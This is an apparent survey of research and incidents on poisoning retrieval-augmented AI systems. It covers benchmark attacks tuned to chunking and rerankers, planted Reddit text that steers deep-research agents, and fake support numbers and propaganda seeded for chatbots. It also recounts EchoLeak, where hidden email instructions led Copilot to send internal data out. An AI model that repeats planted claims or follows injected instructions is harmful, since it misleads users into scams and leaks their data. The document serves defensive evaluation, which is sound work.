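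The four models in the Qwen family, which include Alibaba's, were easy targets for text made for almost any model in the table, although the team emphasizes transfer within the family. OpenAI's model was the hardest target, yet text made for it transferred well, with an average retrieval rate of 74% across all eight models, including OpenAI's own. Transfer therefore depends on the direction, and a test from model A to model B is weak evidence of how well text transfers from B to A.

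All the figures are multiples of 10%, so each is probably based on only about ten questions. The gap between OpenAI's model and the Qwen models is still too large to be due to chance. This gap gives a developer some protection against attackers who guess the wrong embedding model, but none against those who know it or guess correctly. Companies often name the model in documentation or job advertisements, and there are only a few popular choices.

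### How chunking weakens an attack

Chunking can separate the part of a document that gets it retrieved from the part that misleads the model. Suppose an attacker opens a long article with a copy of the user's question, "How long do I have to get my money back?", and gives a false refund deadline several paragraphs later. The retriever may return the opening chunk, which contains no false claim, and miss the chunk with the false deadline because it doesn't contain the question.

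De Stefano and colleagues found this effect in their tests. When the copied question was at the start of the document, the system gave only the false answer to 28 of 119 questions, compared with 23 when the document had no copied question. The figure rose to 46 when the copied question was close to the false claim. Both versions of the attack used a copied question and a false claim, but chunking removed most of the advantage of copying the question when it was at the start of the document.

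Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, propose a measure of the damage, called the signal retention rate:

signal retention = (similarity of the best chunk to the question) / (similarity of the whole document to the question)

A value near 1 means at least one chunk matches the question as well as the whole document did. With chunks of 128 characters, the median was 0.32 for PoisonedRAG, 0.30 and 0.34 for two newer attacks, and 0.81 for the team's own attack, which is designed for different chunk boundaries. With chunks of 512 characters, the values were 0.95 for the team's attack and roughly 0.7 for the other three.

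The low values for PoisonedRAG are hard to explain. A typical PoisonedRAG passage for NQ has fewer than 40 words, including the copied question, so it should fit into one 512-character chunk. Even a 128-character chunk has room for a nine-word question, and a chunk that consists mostly of the question should match it closely. The team may have used longer documents or measured similarity in an unusual way.

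A chunk of 128 characters is also far smaller than most systems use. It holds about 20 words, while OpenAI's default of 800 tokens holds about 600. Pereira and colleagues compared chunks of 512 and 768 tokens, with overlaps of 64 and 100, and found no consistent effect on retrieval or attack success. At normal sizes, a short false review fits in a single chunk. Chunking mainly weakens long planted documents and can't be relied on to stop short ones.

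### How reranking weakens an attack

Nie and colleagues then compared a simple system, which passes retrieved text straight to the model, with one that also splits documents into chunks and reranks the results. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) with GPT-4o. RAG Paradox is a black-box attack, and Joint-GCG optimizes its text for the retriever and the language model together.

| Attack | NQ, simple | NQ, chunking and reranking | MS MARCO, simple | MS MARCO, chunking and reranking |
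|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 88% | 13% | 85% | 15% |
| RAG Paradox | 90% | 15% | 89% | 16% |
| Joint-GCG | 94% | 32% | 90% | 36% |
| Nie and colleagues' attack | 93% | 92% | 90% | 89% |

All four attacks look about equally dangerous in the simple system, but in the fuller one the older attacks lose between half and nearly all of their success, while the new attack loses almost nothing. The main version of the new attack requires the attacker to have open models of the same type as the victim's, but not the victim's own parameters or chunk settings.

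The comparison adds chunking and reranking together, so it can't show how much each contributes. The figures also have problems. In the simple system on NQ, PoisonedRAG had an ASR of 88% while accuracy was 33%, so at least a fifth of the answers must have counted as both correct and successful attacks. The paper also says that removing one part of the new attack caused a 19-point drop, but its table shows a 49-point drop. The large gap between old and new attacks is more credible than any single percentage, partly because a separate study found a similar gap.

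In that study, Yang and colleagues isolated the effect of a reranker. They call its protection a "free lunch" because companies add rerankers to improve answers, and this one was not trained on poisoned passages. Without an attack, it raised accuracy on NQ from 33% to 37%. The next table shows its effect on attacks with five planted passages per question and Llama-3-8B as the answering model.

| Attack | ASR without a reranker | ASR with a reranker |
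|---|---|---|
| CorruptRAG-AS | 86% | 3% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 85% | 27% |
| Plain false text | 37% | 28% |
| Adapted attack, no access to the system | 92% | 63% |
| Adapted attack, knows the reranker | 82% | 72% |

Without a reranker, CorruptRAG-AS looked more than twice as dangerous as plain false text. Adding a reranker nearly eliminated the success of CorruptRAG-AS but reduced that of plain false text by only nine points, leaving plain false text far more dangerous of the two. A reranker can favor a direct, coherent answer over text that merely resembles the question, even when that answer is false.

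The two adapted attacks at the bottom of the table exploit this. In the weaker version, the attacker knows nothing about the system's components but writes false passages that rerankers tend to rank highly. In the stronger version, the attacker also makes small edits that raise the passages' scores from a known reranker. The stronger version succeeded on 59% of NQ questions even with one planted passage per question instead of five.

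An attack designed for the wrong reranker can also keep much of its effectiveness. On HotpotQA, the attack succeeded 73% of the time against the reranker it was designed for and 66% against another. On MS MARCO, text designed for the second reranker succeeded 58% of the time against that reranker and 39% against the first. Hiding the choice of reranker may therefore help, but less than hiding the choice of embedding model did in the FiQA tests.

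The edits might be easier to spot than the study suggests. By the team's count, they changed only about 1% of the text on NQ, but the printed examples contain obvious typing errors and stray symbols. The team tested a perplexity filter on the version of the attack without these edits, so that test doesn't show whether a filter would catch the stronger version with them.

### When the free lunch is smaller

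Yang and colleagues trained their reranker on 1,000 questions from the same dataset as the test and appended the target question to every candidate. A developer who installs a general-purpose reranker and leaves the candidates unchanged may get less protection.

How well a reranker protects the pipeline also depends on the first-stage retriever. On HotpotQA with Contriever, a reranker held prompt injection to an ASR of 10% and CorruptRAG-AK to 16%. With ANCE and the same type of reranker, the rates were 64% and 57%. A developer therefore can't assume that a good result with one retriever will carry over to another.

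A reranker can only choose among the candidates it receives. The weaker adapted attack succeeded on 76% of NQ questions when the retriever passed on 40 candidates per question, and on 63% when it passed on 100, probably because the longer list contained more good clean passages. This is corpus competition again, at the reranking stage. A longer list takes more time to rerank, but most developers can easily test one.

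Using keyword search in the first stage also made the adapted attacks less successful. With BM25, which ranks documents by the words they share with the question, the weaker attack's success rate on NQ fell from 63% to 41% and the stronger one's from 72% to 49%. Pereira and colleagues, however, found that BM25 was the most vulnerable of their three retrievers. Their planted passages repeated the question and its key terms, which helps a passage rank highly in a keyword search. Yang and colleagues' passages also contained the question, but a reranker then rescored them. Neither result shows that keyword search is safer or more dangerous in general.

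### Adding a second database

Many companies search several databases at once, such as a public help site and an internal archive. Pereira and colleagues included this setup in their 432 configurations, which also varied the retriever, the number of retrieved passages, the chunk settings and the answering model. They used 100 pairs of similar questions from HotpotQA and MS MARCO. They made the second database by copying the first, and planted false passages in one or both.

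The team used a regression to estimate the average effect of each change on ASR.

| Change | Average effect on ASR |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B instead of Llama 4 Scout | +17 points |
| Graph-based retriever instead of BM25 | −14 points |
| Embedding-based retriever instead of BM25 | −7 points |
| Clean second database added | −4 points |
| Second database also poisoned | +6 points |

Adding a clean copy lowered ASR by about 4 points and raised the share of correct answers by 6. If the attacker poisoned the copy too, ASR rose by 6 points, so two poisoned databases were slightly worse on average than one. A company that automatically copies everything from its help site to its archive would also copy the false review and get no protection from having two databases.

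The clean copy also helps much less than adding correct texts did in RAG Security Bench. Those texts matched the question unusually well, while a second copy of an ordinary document matches it no better than the original. The help desk would probably benefit more from one clear page that answers the refund question than from a second copy of the whole policy manual.

These are averages over very different configurations, and the effect of each setting depended on the others. The combination of dataset and retriever had the strongest joint effect on ASR. The graph-based retriever, for example, resisted attacks much better on MS MARCO than on HotpotQA, and it also led the model to abstain more often. The experiment didn't include a reranker, so it can't show whether a second database would still help after reranking.

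### Testing for both kinds of attacker

A simplified test can overstate or understate the threat. If a developer tests PoisonedRAG without a reranker and measures an 88% attack success rate, that figure overstates the threat from someone who reuses published passages against a system with a reranker. If the developer then adds the reranker and the rate falls to 13%, the new figure understates the threat from someone who writes passages for that system. In Nie and colleagues' tests, an attacker who did this succeeded about 92% of the time.

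The same problem affects comparisons between systems. A reranker that cuts the success rate of CorruptRAG-AS from 86% to 3% would still let plain false text, which takes no skill to write, succeed on 28% of the questions. A team that tested only CorruptRAG-AS might wrongly conclude that it had solved the problem. A test therefore needs at least three kinds of planted text: published attacks, plain false statements, and text tailored to the company's own chunking and reranking.

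A developer can find out which step provides the protection by recording where each planted text fails. For the help desk, the developer would log whether the false review was split between chunks, whether the retriever returned it, whether it survived reranking, and whether the model adopted its claim. If the reranker stops nearly everything, replacing it with a cheaper one affects security as well as cost. If the planted text reaches the model every time and the model rejects it, changing the model might affect security, but changing the reranker will make little difference.

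Some important combinations of attack and retrieval pipeline remain untested. Chang and colleagues did not test their optimized strings against a reranker or a system that combines keyword and embedding search. The strings look like disconnected words, so a reranker that reads them alongside the question might reject them. But the attacks by Nie and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues succeeded because they took reranking into account, and an attacker could try to do the same with hostile instructions.

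## Evidence from deployed systems

The experiments described so far used corpora that researchers built or froze. Products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews (the AI-written summaries at the top of Google's search results) search the live web instead. Anyone can publish there, and competing pages, moderators and search-engine filters affect which text reaches the model.

Evidence about such products comes from staged attacks, audits and incident reports.

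| Evidence | How people collect it | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged attack | Researchers plant false text and count how often it changes the answers | Whether an attack works, and at which step it fails | How often real attackers try it |
| Audit | Testers ask ordinary questions and check the answers for false or dangerous content | How often people who ask such questions get bad answers | Whether an attacker caused them |
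| Incident report | Someone notices a case and describes it | That a real attacker used a method and it worked at least once | How many attempts failed, and how many successes nobody noticed |

### A simulated attack on research agents

A deep-research agent turns one question into many web searches, reads the results and writes a report with citations. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, tested whether an attacker could influence these reports by adding a sentence or two to a page that anyone can edit, such as a Reddit thread. (This team, from Cornell Tech, is not the one behind RAG Security Bench.)

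The attacks targeted three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. All three used Google's search results, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the text. The 176 test questions covered 11 topics, including canceling a Comcast subscription, antivirus software, dating apps and places to eat brunch.

False posts on Reddit would have misled real people, so the team placed a program between each agent and the search engine. The agent searched the real web, and if the results included the target page, the program added the planted text to the agent's copy. Otherwise, the program changed nothing. Nobody outside the experiment saw the false text, and the attack could work only if Google ranked the target page high enough to appear in the agent's results.

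Before planting anything, the team measured how much the agents relied on sites with user-generated content. These sites supplied 17% of the pages Co-STORM retrieved, 19% of STORM's and 23% of OmniThink's, and more than half of those pages came from Reddit. For each agent, at least 10 of the 11 topics had an editable page that the agent retrieved for two or more questions. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for 11 different questions about product comparisons.

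The agents choose their own search terms, which an outsider can't predict. But many different searches on one topic lead to the same few threads, so the attacker doesn't need to know the question.

The team could not run the attack on OpenAI Deep Research or Gemini Deep Research, because those products search on company servers. Instead, it counted how often they cited user-generated content. Such content made up about 12% of Gemini's citations and 0.4% of OpenAI's (3 out of 748). OpenAI's product therefore looks much less exposed, though an agent can use a page without citing it.

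### How often the planted text reached the report

In the main test, the team chose the editable page that each agent retrieved most often for a topic, then added about 13 words to the search engine's snippet for that page. The added words promoted something made up, such as a Mexican restaurant in Austin. The table gives the results with one target page per topic.

| Agent | Retrieved the planted text | Cited the page | Named the invented product or business | Named it, when the text was retrieved |
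|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 61% | 31% | 51% |
| STORM | 76% | 55% | 37% | 49% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 34% | 22% | 38% |

The third column is the product of the first and last, just as the formula at the beginning multiplies retrieval by adoption. The success rates of 38% to 51% in the paper's abstract cover only runs in which the agent retrieved the planted text. Across all runs, the attack succeeded 22% to 37% of the time.

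The topic affected the results as much as the agent did. When STORM retrieved the planted text, it always named an invented roadside-assistance company but never named an invented cryptocurrency investment. The team suspects that the model is more skeptical of unknown cryptocurrencies. For weight-loss supplements, the agents almost never found the same editable page twice, so the attacker had no good page to target.

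After news coverage of an early draft, moderators of a Reddit group on medical supplements reported that people were already trying such attacks, and changed the group's rules. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov then ran a follow-up test closer to real use, putting 460 questions from posts in groups of this kind through Co-STORM. The planted text reached the agent in 99 runs, and 46 of the reports (10% of all questions) named a compound that doesn't exist. That was a third of the agent's rate in the main test, because real users' questions were more varied and fewer of them led to the target.

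The snippet test probably favors the attacker because a snippet has only about 25 words, and the search engine that picks them may never pick a new comment far down a long thread. A second version avoids this by giving the agents whole Reddit threads, with about 130 planted words at the very end, on up to three pages per topic. The invented name still appeared in 19% of Co-STORM's reports, 31% of STORM's and 18% of OmniThink's, although the planted words were at most 4% of the retrieved text.

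Two other features of the test raise its rates. The team scored success by string matching, which also counts reports that mention the invented name only to question it. The team also assumed that the post stays online long enough for Google to index it, which sets the probability of entry to 1, but moderators may delete it first. Reddit told the trade magazine AdNews that its newest tools had caught about 25,000 fake posts and comments, but this doesn't give an entry rate without the number that got through.

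One of the defenses the team tested, blocking the eight main sites for user-generated content, stopped this attack. The average quality score that a language model gave Co-STORM's reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The team still considers blocking a loss, because the scores may not capture the value of first-hand experience, which is often why people want Reddit results. That loss would usually be small for a company whose assistant answers questions about its own products.

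A perplexity filter, which removes odd-looking writing, would have made matters worse. The planted text was more fluent than the genuine posts, so the filter would tend to discard real users' posts and keep the attacker's. Comparing reports didn't help either, because the attack changed only a sentence or two. This left a poisoned report more similar to the clean report on the same question than clean reports on the same topic were to one another.

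### A harmless lie on the live web

*AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a test on a finished product rather than a simulation. A BBC journalist got ChatGPT to tell other users that he was a renowned champion hot-dog eater, a title he had made up.

This shows that one person with no special access can change what a major chatbot tells strangers, but it is little evidence of how hard it would be to change an answer that matters. Probably no one else had written about the journalist's hot-dog record, so almost no other pages competed with his claim and nothing in the results contradicted it. A false phone number for Delta Air Lines has to compete with Delta's own website and thousands of travel pages.

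Researchers can ethically plant only harmless false claims in live systems, which limits what live demonstrations can show. They can't, for example, plant a fake phone number for a bank to see who calls it. To study claims like that, they have to rely on simulations or evidence from real crimes.

### Audits of shopping and banking answers

In November 2026, The Verge reported that a company called Podqi had audited chatbots' answers to shopping questions. According to Landymore, the testers asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity about 151 brands, from small labels to Lululemon and Birkenstock, with questions such as where to buy the brand, whether it ships abroad and what its regional websites are. They counted a site as risky if it impersonated a real retailer, revived a defunct one or sold knockoffs.

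Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned the user. If the three chatbots gave about the same number of answers, roughly 9% of all answers showed a risky site and 5% recommended one. ChatGPT warned users in 24% of its answers that showed a risky site, which accounts for most of the warnings, so Perplexity and Gemini must rarely have given one.

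Podqi sells brand protection, so it benefits when brands fear fake shops. That doesn't make its figures wrong, but Podqi chose the brands, the questions and the definition of a risky site, and each choice can change the rates a lot. For example, questions about regional websites produced risky answers more often than other questions did.

The security company Netcraft found much lower rates with a narrower test, according to Antipov (2026) in *Хакеры взломали ИИ-поиск*. It asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity for the login pages of banks and large retailers, and got 2,905 answers containing 20,706 links. Malicious addresses appeared in 1.7% of the answers, or about 50, and made up 0.28% of the links. Perplexity again did worst of the four.

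The two audits are compatible because Netcraft asked about large companies and counted malicious addresses, while Podqi included small brands and counted knockoff shops. Landymore notes that scam sites displaced the real shop most often for smaller brands. This fits the results on corpus competition, since a small brand has few genuine pages.

A small percentage of bad answers can still cause serious harm, because a person who asks for a login page is about to type in a password. In one of the 50 or so bad answers Netcraft found, Copilot's first link for Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, led to a phishing page. Another answer presented a fake shop as the official site of the department-store chain Kohl's.

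The failures have also changed. In Netcraft's 2025 check, many of the wrong addresses were ones the model had invented or their owners had abandoned. In 2026, the assistants recommended working sites that attackers controlled. A working fake site in the search results is much closer to poisoning than an invented address, which is the model's own mistake.

Neither audit shows how many of these sites were planted for AI systems to find. A counterfeit shop that ranks well in an ordinary search can end up in a chatbot's answer even if its owner never targeted chatbots. To find out whether chatbots add to the danger, an auditor would have to run the same questions through an ordinary search engine and compare how often such sites appear.

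### Two explanations for propaganda in chatbot answers

Audits have also found Russian propaganda in chatbots' answers, and researchers disagree about why it is there.

NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, ran its first audit of this kind in July 2024. Lawfare reports that ten leading chatbots repeated false stories linked to a Russian influence operation 31.75% of the time. The chatbots treated the "Boston Times" and the "Flagstaff Post", both propaganda fronts, as local newspapers.

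One explanation is deliberate seeding. In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project, a disinformation research group, described what looked like an attempt by the Pravda network, a large set of pro-Russian websites, to influence language models. In a passage quoted by Mind Matters, members of the group call this "LLM grooming" and define it as mass-producing and duplicating false stories online to manipulate models' outputs. National Law Review's *Russia's AI Manipulation Playbook*, which summarizes reporting by The Washington Post, traces the stories from state outlets such as Tass, which the European Union has banned, to other sites that hide where the stories came from.

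The other explanation is a lack of reliable coverage. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, asked four chatbots about Kremlin-linked claims. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Pravda sites, usually noting that the source was unverified or disputed. They conclude that chatbots cite such sites mainly when the search finds nothing better because reliable outlets have published little on the subject.

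The 32% and 5% figures aren't directly comparable because the two studies used different questions and models, about a year apart. In both, the researchers asked about false stories they already knew, so neither figure estimates how often people get propaganda in reply to everyday questions.

The explanations are also compatible, since someone has to publish the false story and it does best where few other pages cover the subject. But they suggest different remedies. If thin coverage is the main cause, more reliable articles on neglected subjects would help, as the added correct texts did in RAG Security Bench. If mass seeding can overcome good coverage, the chatbot companies have to block the sources. Researchers could test this by following one seeded story and asking chatbots the same questions before and after reliable outlets publish on it. If the chatbots stop citing the false story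 once good articles exist, thin coverage was the main cause.

It is also often unclear whether the false story came from retrieval. An answer that links to a Pravda page must have used retrieval, but one that repeats the story without a source may draw on training data. Removing the page from the search results would fix only the first kind of answer.

A case from August 2026 shows how much effort some groups now put into seeding. Wullman (2026), in *124 reports in nine days*, describes the Hanover Institute, an Israel-backed site that presented itself as a think tank and published 124 reports on Gaza, genocide and antisemitism in nine days. It used technology designed to get content cited by chatbots. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* (2026), the reports ran to more than half a million words and had no bylines. An advertising firm created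 the site, and the Israeli government paid the firm nearly a million dollars through subcontracts.

This is good evidence that people with money think seeding works, but neither account measures whether any chatbot's answers changed. It also shows that poisoning can be hard to distinguish from publicity, since a report can promote an opinion without containing a false statement that a benchmark could score.

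### Fake support numbers

The best-documented criminal use of poisoned sources so far is to spread fake customer-service numbers. In September 2026, three Israeli security researchers, Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz, published a study of a campaign they call Dark Sourcery. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) reports that the researchers found active attacks on customers of 374 well-known brands, including Delta, Lufthansa, Airbnb and Citi.

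A customer asks a chatbot how to cancel a flight and gets a scammer's phone number. The person who answers sounds professional but charges far more than the airline would or asks for card details. Scammers write their pages around stressful situations, such as canceled flights, refunds and locked bank accounts, in which people are likely to call at once without checking the number.

The scammers mostly publish on sites that other people own. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские специалисты выявили кампанию внедрения фальшивых контактных данных в ИИ-платформы* (2026) lists government and university websites, Instagram, Medium, GitHub Pages, YouTube video descriptions, and job-search and fundraising pages. Deleting a post doesn't always remove the false number, because, according to Globes, archived copies continue to supply it.

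The researchers built a system that checks answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and AI Overviews, along with their sources. It records an attack when an answer contains a wrong phone number, web address or email address and relies on a source that someone apparently created to mislead. These records are better evidence of intent than a count of risky sites, because they connect the wrong answer to a planted page.

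Most of the attacks did not work every time. The same question could produce the fake number in one run and the real one in the next. OpenAI closed the researchers' report as not reproducible, and Google replied that misleading AI answers were outside the scope of its security bug bounty program.

Repeating a question once is a poor test for an attack like this. Suppose a chatbot gives a scammer's phone number in 5% of its answers to one question. Someone who asks once more to confirm the problem has a 95% chance of not seeing the number. Even with 20 repeats, the chance of never seeing it is 36%, and it takes 59 repeats to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At the same rate, about 50 of every 1,000 customers who ask the question would get the scammer's number.

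Earlier reports described the same kind of scam. ZeroFox's *SEO Poisoning Is Abusing LLMs* (2025) found matching text with fake support numbers in PDFs on government and university sites and on forums such as Goodreads. A Google answer then presented one of the numbers as genuine. Graphika's *Dial F for Fraud* describes an AI summary that sent Apple Pay users to a fake support line. In December 2025, Aurascape, another security company, published a technical report on such numbers. Four groups independently found the same method, so its existence is hard to doubt, even though most of them sell security services.

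The help desk's own defenses can't stop this threat. Even if the company has a clean corpus and a careful model, a customer who asks ChatGPT for the company's phone number gets an answer from the public web. The company can publish the number clearly on its own site and regularly ask the main chatbots for it to see what customers are told.

### A false death in a search summary

Some people poison AI answers as a protest or a joke. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group, r/poison (r/poisonai, according to Reddit's spokesperson), whose members coordinate false posts for AI systems to pick up. The group started in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August.

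In June, its members posted that President Trump had died of rabies. For a while, users who asked DuckDuckGo whether the president was dead got an AI summary stating that he had died of rabies on June 7, 2026. The answer later appeared to have been corrected.

The original post was an obvious joke claiming that Trump had caught rabies from a bite by the vice president, aged 205, after a promise that the bite would make him immortal. The summary kept the name, date and cause of death but left out every detail that showed the post was a joke. A poisoned answer can therefore be much more convincing than its source.

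The question probably helped too, because reliable news sites rarely report that a president is still alive. A search for news of his death may therefore have found little except the joke. Reddit took no action against the group, because it considers the posts clearly satire.

### A private workplace assistant

The cases so far come from the public web, where outsiders can check the answers. The best-known example inside companies is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. Copilot answers employees' questions from their emails and files. An outsider could email an employee hidden instructions. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related topic, the assistant could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and send internal data to the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and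 said it had affected no customers.

EchoLeak is therefore evidence of a weakness, not of an actual theft, and belongs with the staged attacks more than with the fake phone numbers. It matters because entry was so easy. A mailbox is a private corpus that accepts text from anyone who knows the address, and the help desk's ticket system is open to outsiders in the same way. Both are counterexamples to the criticism that it is unrealistic to assume attackers can write to a private corpus.

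It is also a case of indirect prompt injection, like the email experiments by Chang and colleagues. Public evidence of false facts planted in a company's internal documents is much harder to find.

### What nobody has counted

No one knows how often real attacks succeed, because no one knows how many have been attempted. Dark Sourcery reports tens of thousands of malicious pages, but attempts can't be counted by counting pages, because one page may target many questions, and a system that works back from chatbots' answers will tend to miss pages that no answer used. The figure of 374 brands includes every brand with at least one bad answer, so a brand with one bad answer in a thousand counts as much as a brand with hundreds.

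The Hanover Institute's output is easy to count, but no one has reported how many answers it changed.

Attacks inside companies are probably the most under-reported. An employee who gets a wrong refund period from an internal assistant may never find out, or may assume the model made a mistake. A company that discovers an attack has good reason to fix the problem without disclosing it. The small number of publicly reported attacks on private systems is therefore weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

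The companies that run the chatbots have the best data, since they can see every question, source and answer. But if their reporting programs exclude poisoned answers or accept only those that can be reproduced, outsiders' reports won't produce an official count.

Much of the data on how often these problems occur comes from companies that sell protection against them, including Netcraft, ZeroFox, Aurascape and Podqi. Their examples are usually easy to trust because a screenshot can show both a fake phone number and its source, but their rates deserve more caution because they depend on which questions the company chose to ask. An independent audit that repeated Podqi's questions would be more useful than another vendor's audit with new ones.

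All these figures also go out of date quickly. DuckDuckGo's false summary disappeared, and the typical wrong link in Netcraft's tests changed from an invented address to a working fake site within a year. The chatbot companies often change their models, search sources and filters without notice. Podqi's 15% for Perplexity describes the product during the weeks Podqi tested it, and might be too high or too low a month later.

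### How real attackers differ from benchmark attackers

Despite these gaps, the incidents show fairly consistently how attackers work, and it isn't how most benchmarks model them.

| | Most targeted attacks in benchmarks | Reported campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Target | One known question | A topic or situation, such as a canceled flight |
| Amount of text | One to five passages per question | Up to tens of thousands of pages |
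| Location | One test corpus | Many websites, including trusted ones |
| Goal | A chosen wrong answer | A phone call, a purchase or a change of opinion |

Scammers don't need to know how a customer will ask about a refund, because they write about refunds in many places and wait for some question to match. The same approach worked on the research agents. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov used only 80% of the questions on the topic to generate each planted text and held back the rest, so the text could not be fitted to every question in the test.

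The text in these campaigns is mostly ordinary and readable, because it must also convince people who find it through a normal search. Defenses that look for strange wording will miss it. Real attacks do share some techniques with the benchmarks, though. ZeroFox found that scammers wrote their pages as questions, much as PoisonedRAG copies the user's question into each passage.

When a false phone number is repeated on trusted sites, such as a university site, a forum and a video page, the sources look independent, and their agreement looks like some evidence that the number is correct. TrustRAG's clustering might detect the copies, but it might also remove the airline's genuine number, because many pages give it in nearly the same words.

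Antipov cites a Fudan University study in which AI search systems blocked 99.78% of ordinary attempts to manipulate search rankings. Methods designed for AI search roughly doubled the chance that manipulated text would get into an answer, though that chance may still be small. The increase resembles the results of the reranking experiments.

Real attackers also need a much lower success rate than benchmarks are designed to detect. PoisonedRAG became well known for success rates above 90%. A scammer with thousands of pages can make money if one answer in a hundred contains the fake phone number, because posting is cheap and each caller may lose hundreds of dollars. If an attack works 1% of the time, a benchmark with 100 questions would record no successes in 37% of runs, and a developer who saw that result would probably record the attack as blocked.

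A help desk could test for this kind of attack by having one person write twenty different reviews and tickets that falsely mention a longer refund period, without seeing any test questions. A second person, who hasn't seen the false texts, would write several hundred questions about refunds, and the system would answer each one several times. The attack's success rate would almost certainly be lower than PoisonedRAG's, but the test would more closely match the attackers people have caught.

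## Estimating the exposure of one's own system

Most benchmark scores leave out whether an attacker can get text into the corpus, so a developer estimating a particular system's exposure has to assess that separately, starting with a list of everyone who can add text.

### Who can write to each source

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) names three routes into a company's knowledge base: an insider, a customer who files a ticket, and an attacker who can reach a shared drive. The table covers a wider range of sources.

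| Source | Who can add or edit text | Who might notice a bad edit |
|---|---|---|
| Open web | Anyone | A site's moderators, or a user who gets a strange answer |
| Customer uploads and tickets | Any customer | Staff who read the ticket |
| Email | Anyone who knows the address | The recipient, if they open the message |
| Internal wiki | Any employee, or anyone who takes over an employee's account | Colleagues who follow the page's history |
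| Vetted archive | A few named editors | A second editor, before publication |

The developer needs to trace each document to its origin. If a vetted archive imports a supplier's price list every night, anyone who can edit that list can write to the archive. Exposure also depends on who can search the text. If only the customer who uploaded a file can search it, a false claim in the file can mislead only that customer.

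Joint guidance from ASD's ACSC (2025), the Australian government's cyber security center, and American, British and New Zealand agencies describes two further weaknesses in copies of web pages. If a website's domain expires, someone else can buy it and replace the pages. For some lists of web pages used as AI training data, buying enough expired domains to poison the data costs as little as $60. Wikipedia publishes snapshots at known times, so an attacker can make a false edit just before one and have it copied before editors remove it. The guidance is mainly about training data, but a RAG corpus built from the same pages has the same weaknesses. Comparing each page's hash (a short code computed from its contents) with an earlier one would expose the replaced page but not the Wikipedia edit, because the false text is already in the first copy.

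For an assistant that searches the web, "anyone can write" is too crude a description, because publishing on a government site is much harder than posting on a forum. In *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes*, Mochizuki and Noguchi (2026) rate each cited publisher's "content-injection barrier", or how hard it is for an outsider to publish there, as low, medium or high. They collected 3,861 answers to questions about American and Japanese political parties from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini Flash 2.5, all with web search. Some assistants mostly cited primary sources, while others cited low-barrier sites more often. The difference seemed to come from the search step, since assistants that cited few primary sources had also found few.

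The study measured which sources the assistants relied on and did not test whether an attack would work. A developer could rate the sources in a month of logs the same way. If many have a low barrier, the developer could change the search settings before changing the model.

### What official guidance asks for

In its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning attacks, the US standards institute NIST (2025) uses the term "resource control" for the ability to change documents or web pages that a model will read. It lists PoisonedRAG under indirect prompt injection, so its advice on such injection covers false facts as well as hostile instructions.

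NIST warns that current defenses don't fully protect against these attacks. It suggests that developers assume an injection will succeed and limit the damage, for example by using several models with different permissions. Separate permissions help against a malicious instruction to send customer data to a stranger, but they do little to stop the help desk from giving a customer a false refund period of 90 days, because answering a customer requires no special permission.

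OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance for software developers, covers RAG in OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*. It asks for four things:

- access controls that keep different groups' data separate in the index
- checks on data, which should come only from trusted and verified sources
- a review whenever a developer combines data from several sources, with labels that control access
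- logs of retrieval activity that nobody can alter

A vetted archive can meet the second request, but an assistant that searches the web or a help desk that indexes customers' tickets can't. These systems can still label outside text and handle it differently. The entry also sets no pass mark, so a company could follow all four recommendations without knowing how often its system would be misled.

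OWASP updated its list of the ten main LLM risks in August 2026. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the entry on vectors and embeddings dropped from eighth place to ninth but kept the same scope. NIST is adapting its general security controls to AI. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, lists generative assistants as a proposed use case, but its downloadable outline covers predictive AI.

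### Two systems with the same score

Suppose attacks succeed 90% of the time against two systems on a benchmark that plants poison in the corpus. Each system retrieves the poison for 95% of the questions, and its model adopts the poison in 95% of those cases (0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90). One system searches a vetted archive, and the other searches the open web.

For this estimate, entry is the chance that poisoned text on the topic is searchable when a user asks. If such text is rare, then

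entry ≈ (poisoned texts that get in per year) × (days each stays searchable) / 365

Suppose one false document gets into the archive every 100 years and stays for four days. The probability of entry is then 0.01 × 4/365, or about 0.01%. For the web, suppose there is a 50% chance that someone has published false text on the topic. The probability of retrieval also needs a new estimate for the web, here 5%, because the attacker doesn't know the user's exact question and many genuine pages compete with the false text.

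All the estimates and ranges in the table are invented. The "Result" columns give the chance that an answer is misled as one term varies across its range and the other two stay at their estimates.

| Term | Archive: estimate (range) | Result | Web: estimate (range) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | 0.01% (0.001–0.1%) | 0.0009–0.09% | 50% (20–90%) | 1.0–4.3% |
| Retrieval | 95% (80–99%) | 0.008–0.009% | 5% (0.5–25%) | 0.2–12% |
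| Adoption | 95% (80–99%) | 0.008–0.009% | 95% (40–99%) | 1.0–2.5% |

Under the central estimates, the archive misleads about one user in 11,000 and the web assistant misleads about one in 42, although their benchmark scores are identical.

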